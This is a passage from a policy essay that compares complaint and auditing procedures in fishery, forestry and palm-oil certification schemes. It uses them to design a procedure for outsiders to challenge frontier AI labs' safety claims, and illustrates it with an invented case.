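ASI oversees the certification bodies in all three schemes and now also investigates most fishery objections. FSC (2026) says that ASI began in 2005 as the FSC's own accreditation body. ASI in North America's *Governance* says that the FSC owns the North American company and that this company is a sister of the original German one. Sister companies have the same parent, so the FSC owns the organisation that reviews complaints about the certification bodies that apply its standard.

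ASI earns its income from the certification bodies it oversees, which pay for accreditation and inspections, and from the standard-setters that hire it. The certification bodies' fees create less of a conflict than the fees a fishery pays its certification body, because a firm that wants to certify fisheries under the MSC's standard can't choose a more lenient accreditation body. But the MSC chose ASI and could replace it.

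ASI may still be reluctant to punish a large certification body. At its peak in May 2010, one firm was conducting 60% of all active MSC audits. Suspending a firm of that size would have cost ASI fees and held up dozens of fisheries. ASI also has a stake in its past judgements, because if it finds that a certification body assessed a fishery badly, people may ask why it had not noticed the firm's poor work before.

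The FSC describes ASI's services as impartial. ASI in North America says that a committee of outside experts independently makes its decisions about firms' accreditation. This protects those decisions, but ASI's technical staff investigate objections to fishery certificates. Nobody has published evidence that FSC ownership or certification fees changed the result of an objection. The MSC has used ASI for most objections only since February 2025, so there are few decisions to study.

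### What reviews of the RSPO found

In 2013, the RSPO's general assembly of members told the board to strictly separate its powers from the handling of complaints. The Secretariat then commissioned a review by Jonas, who found that both complainants and accused companies had "fundamental concerns" about the system's transparency and independence. Fewer companies would presumably have complained about the panel if they had controlled it, but neither side's dissatisfaction is strong evidence, since a company that loses a case has a motive to call the panel biased.

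In 2022, the RSPO hired The Remedy Project, a consultancy, to review the procedure again. The RSPO's published terms for the review included identifying potential conflicts of interest among the Secretariat, the board and the complaints panel. In its January 2025 recommendations, The Remedy Project said that a panel of volunteers from RSPO members had the benefit of representing many interests but needed stronger safeguards for its independence. It proposed that at least two of the five panel members come from outside the RSPO and that the RSPO pay them.

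This change would help, but RSPO members would still have a three-to-two majority and could outvote the outsiders. The outsiders could make a biased decision harder to hide, though, because the panel has to record any dissenting views.

The Remedy Project also found that the RSPO had asked accused companies to pay for independent investigations. This is the clearest conflict of interest in its report, because the panel relies on investigators for much of its evidence. An investigator might be tempted to please the company that pays, even if the panel chose the investigator and set the questions. The Remedy Project says only that the practice may lead people to perceive a conflict, and does not claim that any investigator changed a finding. It recommends that the RSPO pay from a protected fund instead.

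Some of the other recommendations could disadvantage complainants. The Remedy Project would allow appeals only over procedural faults or misconduct that affected the decision. The Kapa people, whose successful appeal attacked the first panel's reasoning, might not have qualified under this rule. The Remedy Project would also keep cases off the RSPO's public list while the two sides negotiate, to give companies more reason to settle. This might produce more agreements, but outsiders would know less about them.

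RSPO (2025) responded by publishing the recommendations and inviting comments until March 28. It correctly stressed that the review had recognised the RSPO as a leader among similar schemes. The RSPO does not appear to have since announced that it will put outsiders on the panel.

In 2018, supporters of Kerunang and Entapang, the villages that had complained about PT MAS in 2012, filed a complaint against the RSPO itself. They took it to the national contact point in Switzerland, where the RSPO is registered. This government office handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They argued that the RSPO had failed to follow its own rules on protecting communities' right to consent to the use of their land, and had therefore probably breached the OECD guidelines too.

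The evidence of delay in the PT MAS case is strong, but weak management could have caused the delay as easily as industry influence. A national contact point also works mainly by mediation and can't order a remedy. The complaint is therefore an allegation that the RSPO handled one case badly, which is much weaker than a finding that palm oil companies control its panel.

The nonprofit MSI Integrity studied 40 international schemes in which companies and civil society set standards together. Its report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), concluded that such schemes had entrenched corporate power and that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights. Only 13% of the schemes gave a place on their governing bodies to the people their standards were supposed to protect. This supports the worry that villagers and workers have little influence over the rules. But the study did not re-examine a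 sample of complaints, so it cannot show that dispute bodies decided them wrongly. The FSC can also reply that companies are a minority on its board, and the RSPO can reply that NGOs have seats on its board.

### Do auditors favour the companies that pay them?

Researchers have better data on the firms that audit companies than on the bodies that hear complaints. *Micro-Level Interactions in the Compliance Processes of Transnational Private Governance* (Auld and Renckens, 2018) covers all 312 fisheries that sought MSC certification between 1999 and November 2015. Two firms carried out just over half of the audits. Moody Marine, later part of Intertek, did 116, and Food Certification International did 47.

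Fisheries may have preferred firms that gave higher scores. Among fisheries whose audits began before 2007, those certified by Moody scored 88.1 on average, while those certified by SGS scored 83.4. Moody later dominated the market, and SGS carried out only eight audits in total. But three of SGS's first four audits drew objections, which is surprising if SGS was just the strictest firm. SGS may have had more difficult fisheries, which would explain both the low scores and the objections.

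The later figures do not fit the idea that lenient firms win business. Food Certification International grew quickly after 2007, though its scores averaged 84.9, lower than Moody's 86.7 in the same period. It may have attracted fisheries because it was faster. Its certifications took an average of 555 days, compared with 864 for Moody's. Auld and Renckens call the evidence on leniency suggestive, and they did not adjust for the kinds of fisheries that chose each firm.

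They also found that certification bodies shared experts. Of the 281 experts who had worked on audits, 54 had worked for at least two firms. A fishery or an objector that distrusted one firm's assessment might therefore meet the same expert at another. This overlap makes a second firm's opinion less independent, but it is not evidence of bias, because sharing experts can spread good practice as well as bad.

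An experiment can answer the question more convincingly, because chance decides which companies get which kind of auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran one in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The two-year experiment covered 473 factories, of which the researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system with four changes:

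- the factory no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- other inspectors repeated some of the auditor's measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was badly corrupted. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on hiring more honest people. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, which is a modest reduction relative to how much pollution varied between factories.

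This is the best causal evidence on what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. However, the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment and how much from the repeated measurements. Auditors who know that someone may check their readings have a reason to report honestly no matter who pays them.

The lesson applies less strongly to dispute bodies. A palm oil company does not choose the RSPO panel that judges it, and the panel does not depend on that company for its next job. A panel's decisions are also harder to check. An inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but two honest people may disagree about whether a company controls another business or whether a village gave its consent. Random appointment might therefore remove favouritism from a panel without making its decisions much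 more accurate.

The experiment applies more directly wherever the company still chooses or pays whoever checks it. This is true of the certification bodies in all three schemes, some RSPO investigators and the assessors embedded in frontier labs.

### Which forms of influence are documented?

The rules and reviews show that industry has influence over the people and money involved in complaints. RSPO members judge other members, some accused companies have paid for the investigation, and the FSC owns the body that reviews its certification firms. There is also experimental evidence that such arrangements can distort auditors' results, but it comes from factories in Gujarat, not the three schemes.

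The claim that industry influence has changed a dispute body's decisions remains an allegation. RSPO panels have ruled against subsidiaries of Wilmar and Golden Agri-Resources, two of the largest palm oil groups, and the FSC has expelled major timber companies, which would be unlikely if the industry had complete control. A smaller bias is still possible, such as more leniency about a company's missed deadlines than about a village's. A blind review of closed cases could detect such a bias, but the schemes would have to open their files to the reviewers.

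## How should a procedure for challenging AI safety claims be designed?

The certification schemes have tried many of the options for designing a challenge procedure. Some of their solutions will not work for AI safety claims, because frontier labs differ from fisheries and plantation companies in ways that affect nearly every design choice.

### Limits of the comparison

Frontier labs hold no safety certificate and can sell their models without one, so a dispute body has nothing to suspend. A fishery, by contrast, loses its eco-label if it loses its certificate. The dispute body's power over a lab has to come from a contract the lab signed in advance, from the lab's customers or from the law.

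A dispute body for AI would also depend on a handful of companies for its cases and evidence. Only six companies have accepted the White House's deadline for hiring auditors, whereas more than 300 fisheries had sought MSC certification by 2015. With so few companies, the body would probably decide too few cases for anyone to detect bias from its record.

A lab may also replace its model within weeks, before a slow challenge is decided. An objector to a five-year fishery certificate can wait nine months for a decision and still affect most of the certificate's term.

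Some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. The prompts that led a model to help with a biological weapon could harm people, unlike a satellite map of cleared forest. The people at risk from an AI catastrophe may also have no link to the lab, not even as users of its model, whereas a village knows when a plantation has taken its land.

A challenge procedure should require labs to keep the model version, settings and test records behind each safety claim, so that a lab can rerun a disputed test months later. People challenging claims about fishing don't have this option, because nobody can repeat a fishing trip to find out whether an albatross died.

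### Who has proposed what?

The most detailed legislative proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since its referral to two committees on July 23. The bill's strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" to assess whether its safety framework and practices were adequate at least every six months.

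The lab would choose the verifier, but a Commerce Department official would license verifiers and could revoke a licence if models a verifier had approved turned out to be poorly safeguarded. The lab would also need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework, a check that *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* had already proposed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* supports having one outsider judge whether the framework is good enough and another judge whether the lab follows it.

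Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, also supports the bill and wants verifiers to compete. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms. States have been considering similar ideas. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that a California bill failed this session, while Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five approved verifiers.

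That essay, which AI Frontiers also published, opposes letting labs hire their verifiers. It argues that to police the verifiers, a government would need the same expertise and independence it was trying to get from them. It would give insurers a role because they pay when something goes wrong, and so have a reason to assess risk accurately. The essay draws this lesson from the history of Underwriters Laboratories, a private product certifier. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a precedent. They began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. However, boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn the risks, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

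*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. The idea is based on the US board set up after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The paper also proposes letting an auditor and a lab settle disagreements by arbitration, but it describes no equivalent for an outsider who thinks the auditor was too lenient.

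Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, review safety claims in the papers it publishes. Authors would list each claim and the evidence for it. If the evidence were too sensitive to publish, a confidential panel of five to seven people would examine it. The panel would begin with at most five papers per conference. This could improve the research that labs cite, but labs publish system cards on their own websites and can avoid the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs want the legitimacy of peer review. That is true of some research, but less obviously true of a release announcement.

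Two other proposals concern a shared system for reporting flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that would send each report to every organisation subscribed to a tag, such as a model's name. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a working version they built after consulting 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Someone reporting a flaw fills in as few as six fields and can send the report to many developers and public databases at once.

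| Proposal | Who can start a check? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The lab must commission one; the Commerce Department can order more | A licensed verifier, hired by the lab |
| Auditor of auditors | The lab hires the auditor | The auditor, under the new body's supervision |
| NeurIPS review | Authors who submit a paper | Conference reviewers or a confidential panel |
| Shared flaw reporting | Anyone | Nobody; each recipient chooses how to respond |

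Only flaw reporting is open to everyone, but it does not produce a ruling. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no right for outsiders to bring a challenge under the FRONTIER Act. A challenge procedure would let outsiders contest a claim and get a ruling, and it could use the proposed auditors and verifiers as its investigators.

### Who may bring a challenge?

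A procedure could accept challenges only from people the model has harmed, only from those who took part in an earlier review, only from approved organisations, or from anyone with a documented objection. The first option excludes nearly everyone until after a catastrophe. The second, which the MSC uses for objections, makes little sense when the lab decides who reviews its models before release. The last, which the RSPO uses, fits AI better and would admit employees and rival labs as well as researchers and campaign groups.

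Allowing rivals to file challenges invites abuse, since a competitor could use them to damage a lab's reputation or slow its sales. Seafood companies have used the MSC's procedure against each other. *Objection Filed to Proposed MSC Certification of Swordfish Fishery* reports that Day Boat Seafoods objected to the certification of another company's swordfish fishery, partly because of how the assessment compared with others of the same stock. But rivals can also be right. The US pollock fleet correctly objected that seven scores in a rival's assessment were poorly justified. Rival labs also have the expertise and computing power to find faults that a small charity would miss.

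Rival labs should be allowed to file challenges, but the procedure should remove the rewards for abusing it. Rivals should declare their interest, receive none of the challenged lab's confidential records, and pay costs if they file in bad faith. Filing a challenge should not by itself delay a release.

### Fees and help for challengers

The MSC's figures show how much the value of a challenge depends on the result the challenger wants. The MSC counted 46 contested assessments, of which four in five changed and two ended in refusal. If each had drawn one objection at $8,000, the fees would have been:

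- for all objections, 46 × $8,000 = $368,000
- per refusal, $368,000 ÷ 2 = $184,000
- per assessment changed, $368,000 ÷ (0.8 × 46) = $10,000.

A group that wanted better monitoring of seabird deaths could regard $10,000 as good value, but one that wanted to stop a certificate faced odds that few charities would accept. These figures are rough averages that exclude lawyers, travel and staff time, and some assessments drew several objections. SeafoodSource's *MSC reduces cost cap on objections* reports that the MSC cut the maximum fee from £15,000 to £5,000, then about $8,000. At the old maximum, all three totals would be three times as high.

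A procedure for challenging AI safety claims could charge a flat fee, take a refundable deposit, vary the fee with the challenger's income, or charge nothing. Free filing is the simplest way to avoid excluding people with good evidence but little money. But it isn't enough. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) let villagers file complaints, but few managed to do so without help from an NGO. Challengers may need an expert to write up their evidence and computing time to repeat a test. A fund could pay for both once a challenge passes an initial check.

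Free filing could also overwhelm the dispute body with weak complaints, especially now that AI can draft a plausible one in minutes. A fee would reduce their number, but it would deter a graduate student far more than a company. The body could instead limit how many open challenges each person or organisation may have, and reject any that do not identify a particular claim, a reason to doubt it and some evidence.

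### Access to evidence

The dispute body could rely on published documents, see the lab's confidential records itself, or share those records with the challenger. If it relied only on published documents, it would lack the same information as any reader of a system card. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other necessary information. A dispute body needs at least as much access.

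Labs would object that more access means more leaks of trade secrets and dangerous knowledge. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose keeping sensitive material in a secure facility, banning local copies and logging everyone who opens a file. If evidence is too dangerous to share even there, they would let the lab mention the claim it supports as context, but not use that claim to show that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. Labs would then gain no advantage by calling their weakest evidence secret.

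Secure access still leaves the challenger unable to answer evidence they cannot see. FSC complainants have this problem because they receive only a summary of the investigation. In some national security cases, British courts appoint a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, to represent the excluded person. An AI panel could appoint a vetted technical expert to represent the challenger. If the lab refused to provide records, the panel should be able to count the refusal against the lab, as an RSPO panel can.

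### Deadlines

Fixed deadlines matter more for AI than for fisheries or forests. The RSPO sets no time limit on investigations, and some of its complaints have taken years. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab would have 14 days to say how it would fix problems identified in a verifier's report, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. A dispute body could decide a question about documents in two weeks and a question that required new tests in five or six weeks.

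Labs may fear that a challenge will delay a model that is safer than the one it replaces. The procedure can address this by letting the model stay on sale during the challenge, unless the panel finds a strong case that serious harm is likely. The Marine Stewardship Council does something similar when a certified fishery seeks renewal. According to its *Alaska salmon fishery recommended for recertification following objections*, that fishery kept its certificate while objections were decided. Challengers, in turn, may not have time to gather good evidence, so the procedure should let anyone bring a new challenge when new evidence appears, which the hake and krill objectors could not do.

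Deadlines must also apply equally to both sides. If a lab misses one, the panel should decide on the evidence it has, so that the lab gains nothing by waiting.

Even a fast decision may come after the lab has released a new model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's conclusion should lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, for example because the lab has changed the model or its safeguards. If a panel finds a fault in a lab's argument, though, the lab should have to fix it before using the argument for the next model.

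### How wrong must a claim be?

A panel that defers to the lab could let it keep a doubtful claim by explaining the claim better, as happened with the pollock scores. A panel could instead repeat the whole safety assessment, but this would be slow and would replace the lab's judgement with the panel's on hundreds of technical choices.

The panel hearing a challenge should judge for itself whether the evidence supports the claim as the lab worded it, but should leave the choice of tests to the lab. The lab should bear the burden of proof because it made the claim and holds most of the evidence.

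A strict panel would not have to reject every safety claim, even though nobody can prove a model safe, because the lab chooses how much to claim. A lab can easily support a statement such as "The model solved 7 of 20 tasks without software tools." Saying "The model is below our danger threshold" requires more evidence, and a lab that lacks it can make the narrower claim instead. The lab should also state before testing which result would change its conclusion, so that the panel can check the claim against that standard.

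The FRONTIER Act would treat safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This benchmark would be hard to use in disputes over safety claims. A panel might have to weigh future medical discoveries against a small chance of mass death, even if the challenger had only questioned whether a test was sound.

### Who decides, and who pays them?

The lab could appoint the panel, as Anthropic selects its external reviewers, or an industry body, a government agency or an independent nonprofit could appoint it. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the RSPO's volunteers show the limits of relying on unpaid members of the same industry. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) uses nine auditing regimes to examine how public and private bodies should share this work.

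Independent reviewers are hard to find in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the labs. They would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake in the company they audit, but would let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude academics who had received money from a frontier lab in the past two years, or who had written a paper with the authors under review in the past five. In their proposal, the conference would assign cases so that authors could not choose a lenient reviewer. A dispute body could combine these rules with random selection from a published list of reviewers.

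Sharing the cost among the labs could make the body they fund dependent on them. Auditors in other fields often see a threat to their independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of their income, and if six labs paid equal shares, each would provide about 17%. A law could fix the payments in advance and forbid labs to withhold them. Government funding would avoid dependence on the labs but expose the body to political pressure.

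Labs may also object to the total cost, which would depend mainly on how many cases needed new tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week. If a dispute body heard 25 challenges a year that took 60 hours each and five that took 1,100 hours each, it would need 7,000 hours, or $1.4 million at $200 an hour. Split among six labs, that would be about $233,000 each, excluding computing and secure facilities. Companies with billions in revenue can afford that.

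### Remedies

A panel could make recommendations, order a correction, require better safeguards, or restrict the model. Recommendations alone are too weak because the lab could ignore them. Orders can fail too. Some RSPO complainants won their cases but received nothing, so someone other than the lab should check that it has complied. In the Danzer case, the FSC used an NGO to check compliance.

A small unelected panel probably shouldn't be able to withdraw a product on which millions of people depend. It could order a lab to correct a false statement and to apply the safeguards that the lab's own framework requires, while leaving any wider restriction to a government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have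 to justify the order if the lab asked for a hearing.

Customers could help enforce a panel's rulings without a new law. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of buying AI systems. A government department could similarly refuse to buy from a lab that has not complied with a ruling.

### Publication

A procedure could require publication of everything, only the final decision, or only decisions in the challenger's favour. Saving Seafood reports that under earlier rules the MSC did not have to disclose details of dismissed objections. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether an objection was weak or the adjudicator was too deferential. AI labs are usually even less open about flaws. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when other models may have the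 same weakness.

A dispute body should publish a short notice of each challenge it accepts, and later publish its decision and reasons. A lab may object that the notice spreads an unproven accusation, so the notice should include the lab's reply. The body should publish dismissals too, because they protect labs against people who repeat failed claims.

The panel should also decide what to redact. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could dispute a redaction, and the Commerce Department would have to review it within 30 days. Outsiders would have to persuade one of these officials to dispute it for them. Letting challengers request a review directly would be simple, because the reviewer could read the redacted passage without showing it to them.

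### What if a lab withdraws?

Companies have left the RSPO to escape a ruling, and a lab could leave a voluntary procedure in the same way. The White House accord, which Semafor describes as "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), gives little protection against this. The companies have also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), but this does not create a penalty for leaving.

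The simplest partial solution is for the panel to finish the case and publish its decision, as the FSC did after Harita's subsidiary gave up its certificate. Labs could also agree in advance, in a contract that a court could enforce, to give a year's notice before leaving and to let the panel keep its authority over any claim published before they left.

Strict exit terms might discourage labs from joining. This is a serious problem for any voluntary procedure, and better drafting won't remove it. A law could remove it, but industry would probably resist. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an earlier federal proposal for licensed verifiers drew pushback over its audits and data-sharing rules. The FRONTIER Act would block states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and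 its sponsors name California's SB 53 as one of the laws they intend it to block. Passing it without a right to challenge safety claims could therefore leave outsiders with fewer options than they have now.

### An invented challenge under two designs

Suppose the lab in the earlier example releases its model, which solved 7 of 20 dangerous tasks without software tools, on March 1, 2027 and claims that the model is below the 50% threshold. A university researcher writes 40 harmless tasks that need the same skills and gives the public model ordinary tools. It solves 22 of them, or 55%, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 69%. She has good reason to doubt the claim but has not disproved it. She files a challenge on March 15.

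| Date in 2027 | Weak design | Stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| March 15 | She pays $8,000 and files with a panel the lab appointed | She files free of charge with an independent panel |
| March 18 | No action | The panel accepts the challenge and publishes a notice |
| March 29 | No action | The lab replies and gives the panel its test records |
| April 12 | No action | The panel supervises a new test on a stored copy of the model |
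| April 19 | No action | The panel publishes its decision |
| April 26 | The panel accepts the challenge | The lab has corrected its card and added safeguards |
| May 10 | The lab replaces the model | The lab replaces the model after testing the new one with tools |
| August 16 | The panel asks the lab to explain its conclusion better | Case closed |
| December 15 | The panel dismisses the challenge | Case closed |

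Under the weak design, the panel considers only evidence that existed when the lab made its assessment, so it ignores the researcher's 40 tasks. In August it agrees that the lab had not explained why 7 out of 20 was reassuring. The lab adds a paragraph saying that 35% is its best estimate and that real users would struggle to do better. The panel decides that a reasonable lab could reach that conclusion, but does not publish its reasons. Seven months after the model left the market, the lab announces that an outside panel has upheld its assessment.

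Under the stronger design, the lab's records show that the model solved 11 of the 20 tasks with software tools, the result the lab had left out of its system card. Twenty tasks are still too few to settle the matter, so the panel orders a test with tools on 60 tasks, made up of the original 20 and 40 new ones written by vetted experts. The model solves 39, or 65%, and the interval is about 52% to 76%.

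The whole interval is above the threshold, so the panel rules that the lab's claim is false for users with ordinary tools. It orders the lab to correct the card within two days and, within a week, to apply the safeguards that its framework requires for models above 50%. An outside evaluator checks the safeguards. The panel publishes the scores and its reasons but none of the dangerous tasks. It also requires the lab to test the next model with tools before repeating the claim, so the ruling still has an effect after May 10.

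The stronger design could also have favoured the lab. If the model had solved only 20 of the 60 tasks, the interval would have been about 23% to 46%, and the panel should have dismissed the challenge. The lab would have had better evidence for its claim than it had published in March. If the lab had refused to hand over its records or to run the new test, the panel could have used the researcher's evidence to rule that the claim was unsupported, but not that it was false.
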